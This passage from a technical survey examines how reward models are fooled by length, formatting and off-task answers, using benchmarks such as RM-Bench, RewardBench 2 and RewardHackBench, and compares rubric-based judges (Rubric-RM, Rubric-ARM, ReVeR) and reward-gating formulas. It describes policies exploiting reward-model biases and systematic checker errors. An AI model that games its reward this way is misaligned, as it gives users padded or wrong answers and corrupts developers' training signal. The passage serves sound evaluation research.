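The word counter gets all three easy comparisons right and all three hard ones wrong. It also gets two of the three normal comparisons right, because the correct detailed and formatted versions are longer than the incorrect ones. Its average is 56%, which looks slightly better than guessing even though its scores don't depend on the physics. A scorer that preferred short answers would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong. High accuracy on hard comparisons is therefore good evidence of resistance to style only when accuracy on easy comparisons is also high.

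Liu and colleagues also report how the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored slightly different answers to this prompt. The correct answer scored 4.48. A copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47, only 0.01 lower. Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong copy raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

In the 2024 results for the chat part, most reward models had the word counter's pattern to some degree.

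| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| FsfairX | 93.3 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 93.8 | 65.6 | 12.8 |
| SteerLM-70B | 41.4 | 60.5 | 68.9 |

SteerLM-70B did best on the hard comparisons in this table, but apparently because it tended to score plainer answers higher. The normal column shows how well a model detects errors when style is equal, and the Skywork model was clearly the best of the four in that column.

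Even the normal comparisons don't match length exactly. Across the whole chat part, wrong detailed answers average 406 tokens and correct ones 351, so a model that favours length will get some normal comparisons wrong too. The hard group also mixes length with formatting, since only the comparison between a concise correct answer and a detailed wrong one in plain text varies length without adding Markdown.

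A more basic problem is that the detailed versions contain more information. In the cat example, the correct one adds who devised the experiment and when. Someone who wanted background might reasonably prefer 400 mostly accurate words with one wrong term to 40 accurate ones, but RM-Bench always counts the answer with the error as worse. Its hard accuracy shows how readily a reward model favors detail and formatting over correctness. That is related to length bias in the strict sense, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding words that contribute nothing.

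### One good answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the basic task harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones. The model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. A model that ranked the good answer above each bad one 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get credit for only 51% of prompts (0.8³). The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several equally good answers and uses its own scoring rule. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

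Focus, the largest domain, has 495 prompts and tests relevance. A language model rewrites each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten versions become the bad answers to the original. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three bad answers discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, their environmental impact and changes in American public opinion. These answers are close to the subject but don't address the question. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every item, so a few of the "off-task" answers may be acceptable replies.

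Precise IF (precise instruction following) has 160 prompts, each ending with an added requirement that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. Each prompt has four answers, only one of which meets the requirement. All four come from the same language model, because otherwise a poor answer that meets the requirement might be compared with an excellent one that doesn't, and it isn't obvious which should score higher. Malik and colleagues also removed requirements that badly damaged the writing and checked by hand that meeting the requirement hadn't made the good answer worse.

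The table gives some of the 2025 scores. Malik and colleagues prompted the general-purpose models both to pick the best of four answers and to rate each answer separately, and reported the better result.

| Model | Type | Focus (%) | Precise IF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 96.2 | 42.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 95.4 | 37.2 |
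| Claude Opus 4 | General-purpose | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General-purpose | 80.5 | 61.9 |

By 2025, the better scalar models made few errors on Focus but often preferred an answer that broke an explicit requirement. The two abilities also respond differently to training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base on two preference collections. Focus scores were 71.3% with the Tülu project's collection and 93.7% with Skywork's, while Precise IF scores were 35.6% and 37.5%.

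The Precise IF score doesn't show whether a reward model enforces word limits, which is what matters for overlong answers. Word limits would be only one of many kinds of requirement, and a model could handle length well but fail on emoji and letters, or the other way round. With 160 prompts, sampling error alone is about eight points either way for a score near 42%, and separate scores for each kind of requirement would be even noisier.

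Different papers' scores on this test aren't always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method, so its results cover 1,263 prompts. Averaging over five domains also gives a different figure from averaging over six.

### Matched lengths in RewardHackBench

Testers can study other errors without the influence of length by making both answers in a pair equally long. *HARVE*, a June 2026 paper that presents a method for editing reward models, also introduces RewardHackBench, a test set that does this for most of its 1,203 pairs. Its professional part has 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, such as an invented court case, a missing step in a legal test or a deleted caveat. Three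 law students reviewed the results. On average, the faulty answers have 1.01 times as many words as the good ones.

The general part consists of LLMBar's 419 pairs, with the Neighbor and GPTInst groups relabelled as off-topic, so it provides new scores for existing items. A model wins a pair only if it scores the good answer strictly higher than the bad one, and guessing would win 50% of pairs. The researchers held out 967 pairs for testing, including all the LLMBar pairs, and tested eight scalar models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. They also tested the models on the hard comparisons from RM-Bench's chat part.

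| Reward model | Neighbor (%) | GPTInst (%) | RM-Bench hard chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.30 | 95.65 | 32.56 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 85.82 | 93.48 | 31.78 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 79.10 | 85.87 | 55.04 |
| InternLM2-20B | 64.93 | 68.48 | 29.20 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 58.21 | 43.48 | 26.36 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 58.21 | 45.65 | 24.29 |
| FsfairX-8B | 50.75 | 57.61 | 20.67 |
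| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.78 | 51.09 | 16.54 |

RM-Mistral's results on the off-topic pairs are within sampling error of guessing. The best model got more than 90% right in both groups, so scalar models can learn to reject an answer to a related question. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since two 3-billion-parameter models beat the 20-billion-parameter one.

The first and last columns rank the models in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.92. Better training data may have reduced both errors at once. Another possibility is that both tests partly measure attraction to polished or longer text, because in the Neighbor group a stronger writer usually produced the off-task answer. The levels are still very different. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B rejected most off-task answers but won only a third of the hard chat comparisons, and only one of the eight models did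 better than chance on those. (RM-Mistral's 16.54% differs from the 12.8% in the 2024 results probably because the later test used 129 chat prompts. The earlier percentages fit 183.)

The professional pairs can hide length bias because the two answers in each pair are similar in length. If a reward model adds a point for every 100 words, both answers gain nearly the same amount and the bonus cancels. RM-Mistral scored the better answer higher in 78.6% to 83.8% of pairs across the three professional categories, despite its trouble with the hard chat comparisons. Even the "Legalese Padding" group tests a preference for jargon, since its faulty answers replace plain wording with legal jargon at only 1.02 times the original word count.

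Results also varied widely across the test's 13 groups. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the faulty answer lower in 74.2% of all test pairs, but in only 21.4% of the pairs where the faulty answer omitted caveats.

### Tasks that need length

All of these tests could overrate a reward model that simply disliked long answers, or fail to expose it. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, March 2026) provides a partial check because it uses tasks that call for long answers: answering open questions, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The five groups add up to 1,584 prompts, although the stated total is 1,816. Each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time, except in reasoning, which uses pairs of answers.

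Huang and colleagues labelled answers by correctness for reasoning tasks and by model judgment, rather than human preference, for the other tasks. For those other tasks, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen answer was better than all three rejected ones.

A scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest overall score at 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. The ranking varied greatly by task. The Skywork model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model on open questions, 87.5% to 59.7%, but trailed it on answers from documents, 57.3% to 77.5%.

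The scoring method also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 73.6% when it chose directly among the answers but only 40.8% when it rated each one separately. It often gave several answers the same rating, and a tie with a bad answer counts as an error.

Chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741. Huang and colleagues argue that this needn't indicate a bias, because detail is valuable in long-form work. That is reasonable, but it means a reward model could score well on the test either by recognising useful detail or by favouring length. A low score could still indicate that a model penalises length too heavily.

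A second test by the same researchers controls length much better. They generated answers to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and made two copies of each answer. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy and harmless statements in the same places in the other. Each copy received one insertion per 1,000 tokens, and the full test has 7,200 pairs.

GPT-4o generally became less accurate as answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than near either end. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied much less with length but was highest when the errors came late. A long bad answer can therefore pass because the judge misses its errors, even if it gives no credit for length. Subtracting a length bonus from the score wouldn't correct such false positives.

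### Old test items and later training

A reward model may also score well on an old test because its developers trained on the test items by accident, or kept adjusting their training data until the score rose. RewardBench takes its prompts and many of its answers from public evaluations, and LLMBar dates from 2023. RM-Bench has new answers, but its prompts also come from public sets.

Leading models on RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. That drop alone doesn't prove contamination, because the newer test has harder domains and a lower chance level. Somewhat better evidence comes from Malik and colleagues, who found that scores on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they trained themselves. This may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

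About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 came from previously unreleased conversations with chatbots, and Malik and colleagues found no overlap with twenty common evaluations. Models scored in 2025 are therefore less likely to have been trained on the test items than models scored later, since the items are now public.

Reward models with good test scores don't always produce good policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The benchmark's Focus subset, which tests relevance, predicts them less well because none of the seven tasks used for comparison tests relevance in the same way. In reinforcement learning with PPO, where the policy writes answers that no fixed test contains,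 reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced policies of nearly the same quality.

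## The gatekeeper stage in Rubric-RM

On RewardBench 2, scalar reward models that rejected nearly every off-task answer still often preferred an answer that broke an explicit requirement. A judge might avoid that mistake by looking for the prompt's requirements before comparing the answers. Rubric-RM, a generative reward model, does roughly this. Liu, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *OpenRubrics* in October 2025 and revised the results in February 2026. One language model writes a rubric for the prompt, and another uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers. The second model starts by naming a gatekeeper criterion, the most important item in the rubric that it can check objectively.

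### Hard rules and principles

A hard rule restates an explicit requirement from the prompt, and a principle describes a general quality such as clarity or focus. The bread prompt, "In at most 30 words, explain why bread dough rises", might get this rubric:

1. The response explains why bread dough rises. (Hard rule)
2. The response has at most 30 words. (Hard rule)
3. The response is accurate. (Principle)
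4. The response avoids unnecessary elaboration. (Principle)

A criterion's type depends on where it comes from, not on how easy it is to check. A program can check rule 2, but rule 1 needs a reader to judge it. A prompt that asks for "a brief answer" also produces a hard rule, even though it sets no exact word limit.

Experts can write good rubrics, but the work is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1-mini write them from existing labelled pairs, including UltraFeedback, Skywork's preference data and collections on science and medicine. The model is given the prompt, both answers and the labeller's choice. It copies out the explicit requirements as hard rules, lists specific reasons why the chosen answer is better, and then rewrites each reason as a principle that would apply to any topic. For example, if the chosen answer correctly calls Zeus a myth, the principle might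 be about factual accuracy. This method, which Liu and colleagues call contrastive rubric generation, includes the rejected answer to steer the model towards criteria that separate good answers from bad ones.

Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses the rubric to pick a winner from each pair, and they keep the rubric only if that winner matches the original label. This removes rubrics that lead to a different choice from the label, but it can't detect a wrong label. If a labeller chose an answer for its length, GPT-4.1-mini still has to justify the choice by some quality of the answer, and "thorough coverage" is an easy justification. The filter would then keep that rubric because it reproduces the label.

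For the science and medical prompts, scalar reward models supplied the labels, so any length bias in those models could enter the rubrics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets. The labels are safer for the group of prompts whose requirements a program can check, because the chosen answer passed every check.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to imitate the surviving examples. One learns to write the rubric and the other to write the judgement and verdict. The training loss for the rubric writer is the usual one for predicting text:

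loss = −Σ_t log p(R_t | x, R_1, …, R_(t−1))

where x is the prompt and R_t is the rubric's t-th token. The two answers don't appear in this formula or in the published prompt for the rubric writer, although the paper's description of how Rubric-RM runs has the writer reading both. The difference matters because a rubric written from the prompt alone can serve for every answer to that prompt, and the writer can't tailor it to one of them.

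The rubric writer's instructions also prohibit criteria with topic-specific references, such as numbers. Taken literally, this would forbid both hard rules in the bread rubric. The published rubrics break the restriction where they need to. A rubric that couldn't mention dough, for example, would provide no way to reject an answer about browning.

### The judge's three phases

Liu and colleagues published the prompt that produced the training judgements. It divides the work into three phases:

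1. In the compliance check, the judge names the single most important objective criterion. A rule counts as objective if the judge can verify it "without opinion". The prompt gives word limits, paragraph limits, output formats and forbidden content as examples, and excludes criteria such as "be creative".
2. In the analysis, the judge checks each answer against every criterion in the rubric, including the gatekeeper, and cites evidence from the answer.
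3. In the final judgement, the judge sums up how the gatekeeper and the other criteria led to its decision, and names a winner.

For the bread prompt, the judge should name the 30-word limit. Answer A and the padded answer B both explain why dough rises, but only A meets the limit, so A wins.

The prompt instructs the judge to pick the winner "using these simple rules", but no rules follow. It doesn't specify that an answer that fails the gatekeeper must lose. Under a strict version, if exactly one answer passed, it would win, and the judge would compare the remaining criteria only if both passed or both failed. Rubric-RM's judge has to infer a priority like this from the word "gatekeeper" and the order of the phases, and use judgement to apply it.

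This flexibility helps when the choice is between the padded answer B and the browning answer C. Strictly enforcing the word limit would favor C, even though it doesn't answer the question. A judge that weighs the whole rubric could still choose B.

But the same freedom lets a judge excuse a serious failure. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models correct rubrics written by people and found that the models sometimes noticed that an answer failed a requirement but ignored the failure. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues call this the "soft-constraint fallacy".

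Fine-tuning may teach the judge to make exceptions to the gatekeeper check, whether or not they are justified. When a labeller preferred an answer that exceeded a word limit, the filter keeps the example only if Gemini also chose that answer. Rubric-RM then learns from a judgement that overrode the gatekeeper check.

The judge also names the gatekeeper with both answers already in its prompt. The criterion comes before the comparison in the written output, but the judge may have begun to favour one answer by then and could pick a criterion that suits it.

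### The character description

Liu and colleagues say their case studies show that rubrics reduce false positives from overly long outputs, but length matters in only one of the two cases they discuss.

The example comes from the Chat Hard section of RewardBench. The prompt asks for a vivid and unique character, described with strong imagery and creative language in fewer than two paragraphs. Answer A is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. Answer B describes a determined young woman, then switches to a multiple-choice question about which option is an example of a character, and then starts describing a character named Lily. RewardBench labels A as the better answer.

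Two other generative judges chose B. JudgeLRM-7B rated B's description as more vivid. RRM-7B, a reward reasoning model unrelated to the robust reward model described earlier, rated B as more detailed and judged both answers to be within the limit. Rubric-RM's rubric had three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles. The other two hard rules required a vivid, unique character and creative language, both of which are matters of opinion. The judge identified the paragraph limit as the most verifiable constraint, found that B broke it, and chose A.

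Liu and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can overlook explicit constraints. RRM-7B doesn't quite fit that description, because it considered the limit and still got the answer wrong. Its choice may not show a preference for length either. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested RRM-7B with the two answers in a fixed order and then reversed them. On one set of instruction-following pairs, its accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, so a single verdict is weak evidence of why it preferred an answer.

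The stray quiz text is the more obvious fault in B, but B failed the gatekeeper check only because the text came with paragraph breaks, which violated the paragraph rule. B would have passed if the same quiz question had been added to the end of a single paragraph. One of the five principles is that the answer should remain cohesive and focused. Applying it might have caught the problem, but the published excerpt of the judgement doesn't rely on it.

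### Carbon capture and a miscounted paragraph

The second case, from the instruction-following test FollowBench, asks whether direct air carbon capture is a significant financial venture. The answer must give an opinion, quote a recent article or study, summarise it concisely, state its publication date and briefly discuss the economic implications. Answer A calls the technology promising, cites a study from March 2023 and concludes that carbon capture could become financially viable. Answer B begins with a clear yes and cites a BloombergNEF report of May 16, 2024. B is labelled the better answer. Two versions of RM-R1, a family of judge models that reason at length before giving a verdict, chose A, and one wrongly stated that B's source had no date.

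Rubric-RM chose B. It decided that A hadn't stated explicitly whether carbon capture is a significant financial venture, a requirement it called "the most objective rule". This is a strange gatekeeper, because deciding whether "promising" and potentially viable amount to a yes takes interpretation. Checking for a date would have been more objective, but both answers gave one, so that check wouldn't have separated them. Perhaps the judge picked the criterion on which the answers differed and called it objective. Its verdict was right, but it interpreted the answers to reach it, as an ordinary judge would.

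Even an objective gatekeeper helps only if the judge applies it correctly. Xu and colleagues describe a prompt about the file-storage program Nextcloud that asks for exactly two paragraphs and the keywords "cloud storage" and "open-source". Both answers have two paragraphs, but answer B never uses "open-source". Rubric-RM made the paragraph count its gatekeeper, miscounted answer A as having three paragraphs, and chose B, even though its rubric also contained the keyword rule that B broke. The judge gave so much weight to one criterion that its verdict depended on a count it couldn't do reliably.

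### Results and what produced them

The table gives Rubric-RM's average score over ten tests and its scores on two parts of RewardBench 2: Precise IF, which tests explicit requirements, and Focus, which tests relevance. "Voting" means the judge produced five judgements and the majority verdict counted.

| Judge | Average (%) | Precise IF (%) | Focus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned, writes and applies rubrics | 57.7 | 8.1 | 44.0 |
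| The same, re-run by Xu and colleagues | 58.9 | 21.9 | 56.6 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 70.1 | 34.4 | 82.2 |
| Rubric-RM-8B with voting | 73.0 | 40.0 | 86.5 |
| Best 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 | 61.7 | 20.6 | 76.2 |
| Best 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 | 71.7 | 30.6 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no rubric | 64.9 | 13.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-mini's rubrics | 71.3 | 42.5 | 79.6 |

Rubric-RM beats the best judge of similar size by 8.4 points on average, the headline figure in the revised paper. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the size of the gain depends on which run of the untuned model is the baseline. Precise IF rose by 26 points and Focus by 38 against the original run, but by only 12.5 and 26 against the re-run. The smaller gains are safer to quote because the two baseline runs differ by 12 points or more on both measures.

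The Gemini rows come closer to isolating the effect of rubrics, because Gemini is the judge in both. With rubrics, its score rose by 29 points on Precise IF and 16 on Focus, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's ordinary Chat section.

The Precise IF scores look very poor for a test on which guessing gives 25%, probably because these judges compare two answers at a time. If the good answer has to win three comparisons, a judge that guesses each time will succeed on only 12.5% of prompts. Even so, 34.4% is far from reliable. Liu and colleagues compared Rubric-RM only with other generative judges in these tests. In Malik and colleagues' earlier results, the best scalar model scored nearly twice as high on Precise IF and also did better on Focus. The scoring procedures may differ, but such a large gap makes it hard to argue that explicit requirements need a gatekeeper.

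These results don't show what the gatekeeper phase contributes, because Liu and colleagues didn't test Rubric-RM with only that phase removed. The gains can be attributed only to the whole method, which includes the rubrics, the filter, the fine-tuning and the instruction to check every criterion. The improvement on Focus probably came from a rubric that restated what the prompt asked, since an objective gatekeeper has little to check when the bad answers discuss a related question.

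Rubric-RM is also slower than the simplest judges. It took 131 seconds on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, while JudgeLRM-7B took 26. RRM-7B was slower, at 203 seconds, as were the RM-R1 models, which took between 171 and 382. Developers who score many answers to the same prompt can save part of that time by writing the rubric once and reusing it.

### Prompts without a length limit

The main limitation appears when the prompt doesn't mention length. If the bread prompt said only "Explain why bread dough rises", the rubric would have no word limit. Both A and B would satisfy the remaining hard rule, and only the principle about unnecessary elaboration would count against B's padding. The judge would have to weigh that principle against anything it counted in B's favor, such as the friendly opening or closing summary.

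Other principles may instead favor longer answers. Rubric-RM's rubric for the Nextcloud prompt calls for "specific, relevant details" and a balance between conciseness and sufficient elaboration. The carbon capture rubric discourages verbosity but also calls for acknowledging benefits and challenges, which takes more words. A judge with a length bias could cite either rubric in favor of a longer answer.

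The scores fit this account. RM-Bench's chat questions rarely depend on a stated length limit. Rubric-RM scored 65.7% on them, compared with 64.2% for the untuned model in Xu and colleagues' re-run. Adding rubrics to Gemini raised its score from 67.2% to 67.9%. These gains are much smaller than those on Precise IF. However, they may also be small because rubrics don't help a judge notice the factual errors in RM-Bench's wrong answers.

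RubricBench is harder still. Zhang and colleagues selected its 1,147 pairs from existing tests, keeping those with a complex prompt, hidden mistakes in the reasoning, or a superficially attractive rejected answer, which included one at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred answer. Liu and Wang (2026) ran Rubric-RM on two of RubricBench's five domains in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. It chose the right answer in 47.7% of chat pairs and 53.7% of instruction-following pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

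Better rubrics might fix much of this. Zhang and colleagues applied the OpenRubrics method to larger models by prompting alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in 38.8% of pairs without a rubric, 57.8% with rubrics it wrote itself and 84.9% with rubrics written by people, who saw only the prompt and not the answers. Rubrics from the OpenRubrics method averaged 15 criteria, but nearly three-quarters of those matched nothing in the human rubric, and more than half of the human criteria were missing. So the larger models could apply a good rubric fairly well but often failed to write one.

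### Rubric-ARM

In February 2026, Xu and colleagues, a group that includes most of the OpenRubrics team, introduced a successor called Rubric-ARM. It fine-tunes a rubric writer and a judge much as before, then improves both with reinforcement learning. The judge trains first, with the writer held fixed, and is rewarded whenever its verdict matches the label. The writer then trains with the judge held fixed, and is rewarded whenever its rubric leads the judge to the matching verdict. The judge's prompt keeps the three phases and still refers to simple rules that it doesn't include.

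Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten tests and 76.2% with voting. It scored 41.9% on Precise IF and 89.4% on Focus. It took 33.5 seconds for 100 prompts, partly because its rubrics are shorter. Reversing the order of the answers changed its accuracy by 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22 for RRM-7B.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a hard rule catches an off-task answer. The prompt defines war at some length, then asks whether a thumb war is physically or psychologically violent. One answer discusses armed conflict and never mentions thumb wars. JudgeLRM preferred this answer as detailed and accurate, and RRM-7B reached no decision. Rubric-ARM's judge rejected it because the first hard rule required the answer to address whether a thumb war is violent. A program could not have checked this rule by counting. The rule worked because the rubric writer had identified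 the actual question despite the misleading introduction.

A mistaken hard rule can be worse than no hard rule. Liu and Wang describe the prompt "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which gives no interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total that is off by about $46,000. Rubric-ARM generated a hard rule that the response must multiply an annual amount by the number of years, though the prompt doesn't mention an annual amount. Neither answer did that, and the judge chose the wrong calculation because it at least produced a number. The result was the same with the answers in either order and in all three repeats.

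Xu and colleagues also trained the judge without its usual extra reward for addressing every criterion before giving a verdict. Accuracy on Precise IF fell from 41.9% to 25.6%, while the overall average fell by only 2.2 points. This is decent evidence that working through the rubric item by item helps with explicit requirements, but it doesn't isolate the gatekeeper's effect, since the reward covers all criteria equally. Voting raised the Precise IF score without the reward to 43.8%, against 46.2% for the full method, so part of the reward's benefit seems to be more consistent judgements.

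### ReVeR

Liu and Wang's own reward model, ReVeR, followed in October 2026 and changes the method more thoroughly. The rubric writer reasons about the prompt alone, and its training examples come from a stronger model that also saw only the prompt. The judge scores each answer singly, without seeing the other one. It can run short Python programs to count words or letters. A formula replaces the judge's final decision:

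S = (number of hard rules met) + (average principle score) / 101

An answer gets 0 or 1 on each hard rule and 0 to 100 on each principle. The principle scores are scaled so that together they add less than 1 to the total, so an answer that meets one more hard rule always scores higher, however badly it does on the principles. This method sets priority by criterion type, whereas Rubric-RM left it to judgement. All hard rules count equally, so no single rule acts as the gatekeeper.

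Here is how the formula would score the bread answers, using invented principle scores. The last column shows the results if the prompt had no 30-word limit and the principle scores stayed the same.

| Answer | Hard rules met | Average principle score | S | S without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 2 | 90 | 2.89 | 1.89 |
| B (padded) | 1 | 60 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| C (browning) | 1 | 80 | 1.79 | 0.79 |

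With the limit, the good answer is safely ahead, but the padded answer scores below the off-task answer about browning because each breaks one rule. Without the limit, the off-task answer drops to last place, and the good answer beats the padded one only because the judge gave it better principle scores. A judge that favored padding would reverse the order of those two.

Under this formula, scores also depend on how the rubric writer divides up the requirements. If the writer splits one instruction into two hard rules, the penalty for breaking that instruction doubles.

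Counting by program fixes a weakness of judges that can only read. One RubricBench prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Answer A has 16 and answer B has 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM produced nearly the same hard rule for this prompt. ReVeR's judge ran a program and chose A in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge, which could only read, marked only B as satisfying the gatekeeper. With the answers in reverse order, it marked both as failing but rated B as closer. It did not choose A in any of its three repeats.

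Liu and Wang compared the systems on eleven tests, including some harder ones, so the averages are lower than in the earlier papers. The ReVeR models have 4 billion parameters and the other two have 8 billion.

| Reward model | Average (%) | Precise IF (%) | Focus (%) | RM-Bench chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9 | 34.4 | 82.2 | 65.7 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3 | 41.9 | 89.4 | 69.2 |
| ReVeR's procedure with an untrained model | 57.0 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 51.4 |
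| ReVeR | 68.1 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 65.9 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer also trained by reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 55.0 | 69.6 | 65.4 |

ReVeR handles explicit requirements better than either predecessor but handles off-task answers worse. This may be partly because its models are smaller. It could also be because ReVeR scores each answer separately, while a judge that compares two answers side by side can detect that one fits the question better. The untrained model's results show that the formula and the programs aren't enough without training.

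Reinforcement learning had the side effect of teaching the rubric writer to add principles. The writer earns a reward only if the preferred answer scores strictly higher, and two answers that meet the same hard rules can still differ on principles. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%, and some of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. This suggests that rewarding rubrics for agreement with labels can remove rules that a gatekeeper needs.

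ReVeR's instructions tell the judge not to reward raw length or penalise a short answer that is adequate. Liu and Wang didn't test the effect of those instructions separately, but they did report how well principles decide between answers that meet the same number of hard rules. These ties made up 41% to 42% of all test pairs, and the average principle score favoured the preferred answer in only 58% to 59% of them, not far above chance. When a prompt sets no length limit, the principle scores would have to catch any padding.

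## Hard gates, soft gates and penalties compared

When a check finds that an answer breaks a requirement, Rubric-RM's judge decides how much the failure counts against the answer. Reinforcement learning usually uses a formula instead, and the choice of formula can determine whether an overlong answer still outscores the alternatives.

### Four ways to combine a check with a score

Let q be an answer's quality score, and let c be 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Developers commonly calculate the reward R in one of four ways:

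- A hard gate gives a failing answer zero: R = c × q.
- A soft gate shrinks a failing answer's score: R = q if c = 1, and R = g × q if c = 0, where g is between 0 and 1.
- A one-sided veto cancels only positive reward: R = q if c = 1, and R = min(q, 0) if c = 0. This requires scores on which an average answer gets about zero.
- A penalty subtracts a set amount λ from a failing answer: R = q − λ(1 − c).

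Suppose an overlong answer has a quality score of 0.9 and a compliant one has 0.6. For the veto, suppose also that the average answer scores 0.5, so the two scores are +0.4 and +0.1 relative to the average.

| Rule | Overlong answer | Compliant answer | The compliant answer wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.9 | 0.6 | never |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0.6 | always |
| Soft gate, g = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | g is below 2/3 |
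| One-sided veto | 0 | 0.1 | its own score is above average |
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | λ is above 0.3 |

Even after the veto, the overlong answer can score higher than the other one. If these were the only two answers, the average would be 0.75 and the centred scores +0.15 and −0.15. The veto would cut the overlong answer's score from +0.15 to zero, which is still higher than the other answer's −0.15.

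Hard and soft gates multiply the score, so they need a scale with a meaningful zero. A scalar reward model's scores don't have one because their offset is arbitrary. If every answer to a prompt scores around −3, a hard gate would move a failing answer to the top by raising its score to 0, and a soft gate with g = 0.5 would raise it to −1.5. Developers therefore have to rescale the scores first, for example to between 0 and 1. A penalty's effect depends only on the gaps between scores, so the offset doesn't matter, but the penalty's size has to suit the spread of the scores.

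A penalty larger than the whole range of quality scores, such as the one in ReVeR's formula, always ranks compliant answers above failing ones, as a hard gate does. It also keeps the failing answers in order of quality, whereas a hard gate gives them all the same score.

### What the check's own errors cost

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers break a rule. A hard gate catches 90% of these, or 180, and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 800, or 40. The 780 answers that pass include 20 violators, so the share of violators falls from 20% to 2.6%. The 40 wrongly rejected answers make up 18% of all rejections. If half of the 1,000 answers broke the rule, then at the same error rates violators would make up 9.5% of the answers that pass.

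A hard gate removes the whole score of each wrongly rejected answer, while a penalty subtracts only λ. Errors in the check also mean the penalty must be larger to work. With the error rates above, the overlong answer averages 0.9 − 0.9λ and the compliant one 0.6 − 0.05λ, so the compliant answer scores higher on average only if λ is above 0.35, compared with 0.3 for a check without errors.

These averages assume random errors. A policy could learn to exploit systematic ones, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

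Researchers can compare the two kinds of error directly in robot control, because they can set the error rates themselves. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) divided tasks into steps and rewarded a simulated robot for progress on the current step. A gate checked whether that step was complete and, if so, switched the reward to the next one. With a perfect gate, the trained policies succeeded in 94.0% of attempts. Success fell to 21.8% when the gate wrongly accepted incomplete steps 30% of the time, but only to 66.0% when it wrongly rejected completed steps at the same rate.

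Part of this difference comes from the task. The gate checks a step repeatedly, so a completed step that it wrongly rejects can pass at the next check. But a wrong acceptance makes the robot start the next step before it is ready. A written answer normally gets only one check, so wrong rejections may matter more for text.

Repeated checks also give a gate more chances to accept an incomplete step. If each check has a 10% chance of making this error, ten independent checks have a 65% chance of making it at least once. On Meta-World, one of the three task collections, the success rate was 12.7% when the gate checked every 16 time steps and 31.4% when it checked every 128. The advantage of the slowest checking was less clear on the other two collections. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem with text.

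### Hard gates against softer rules

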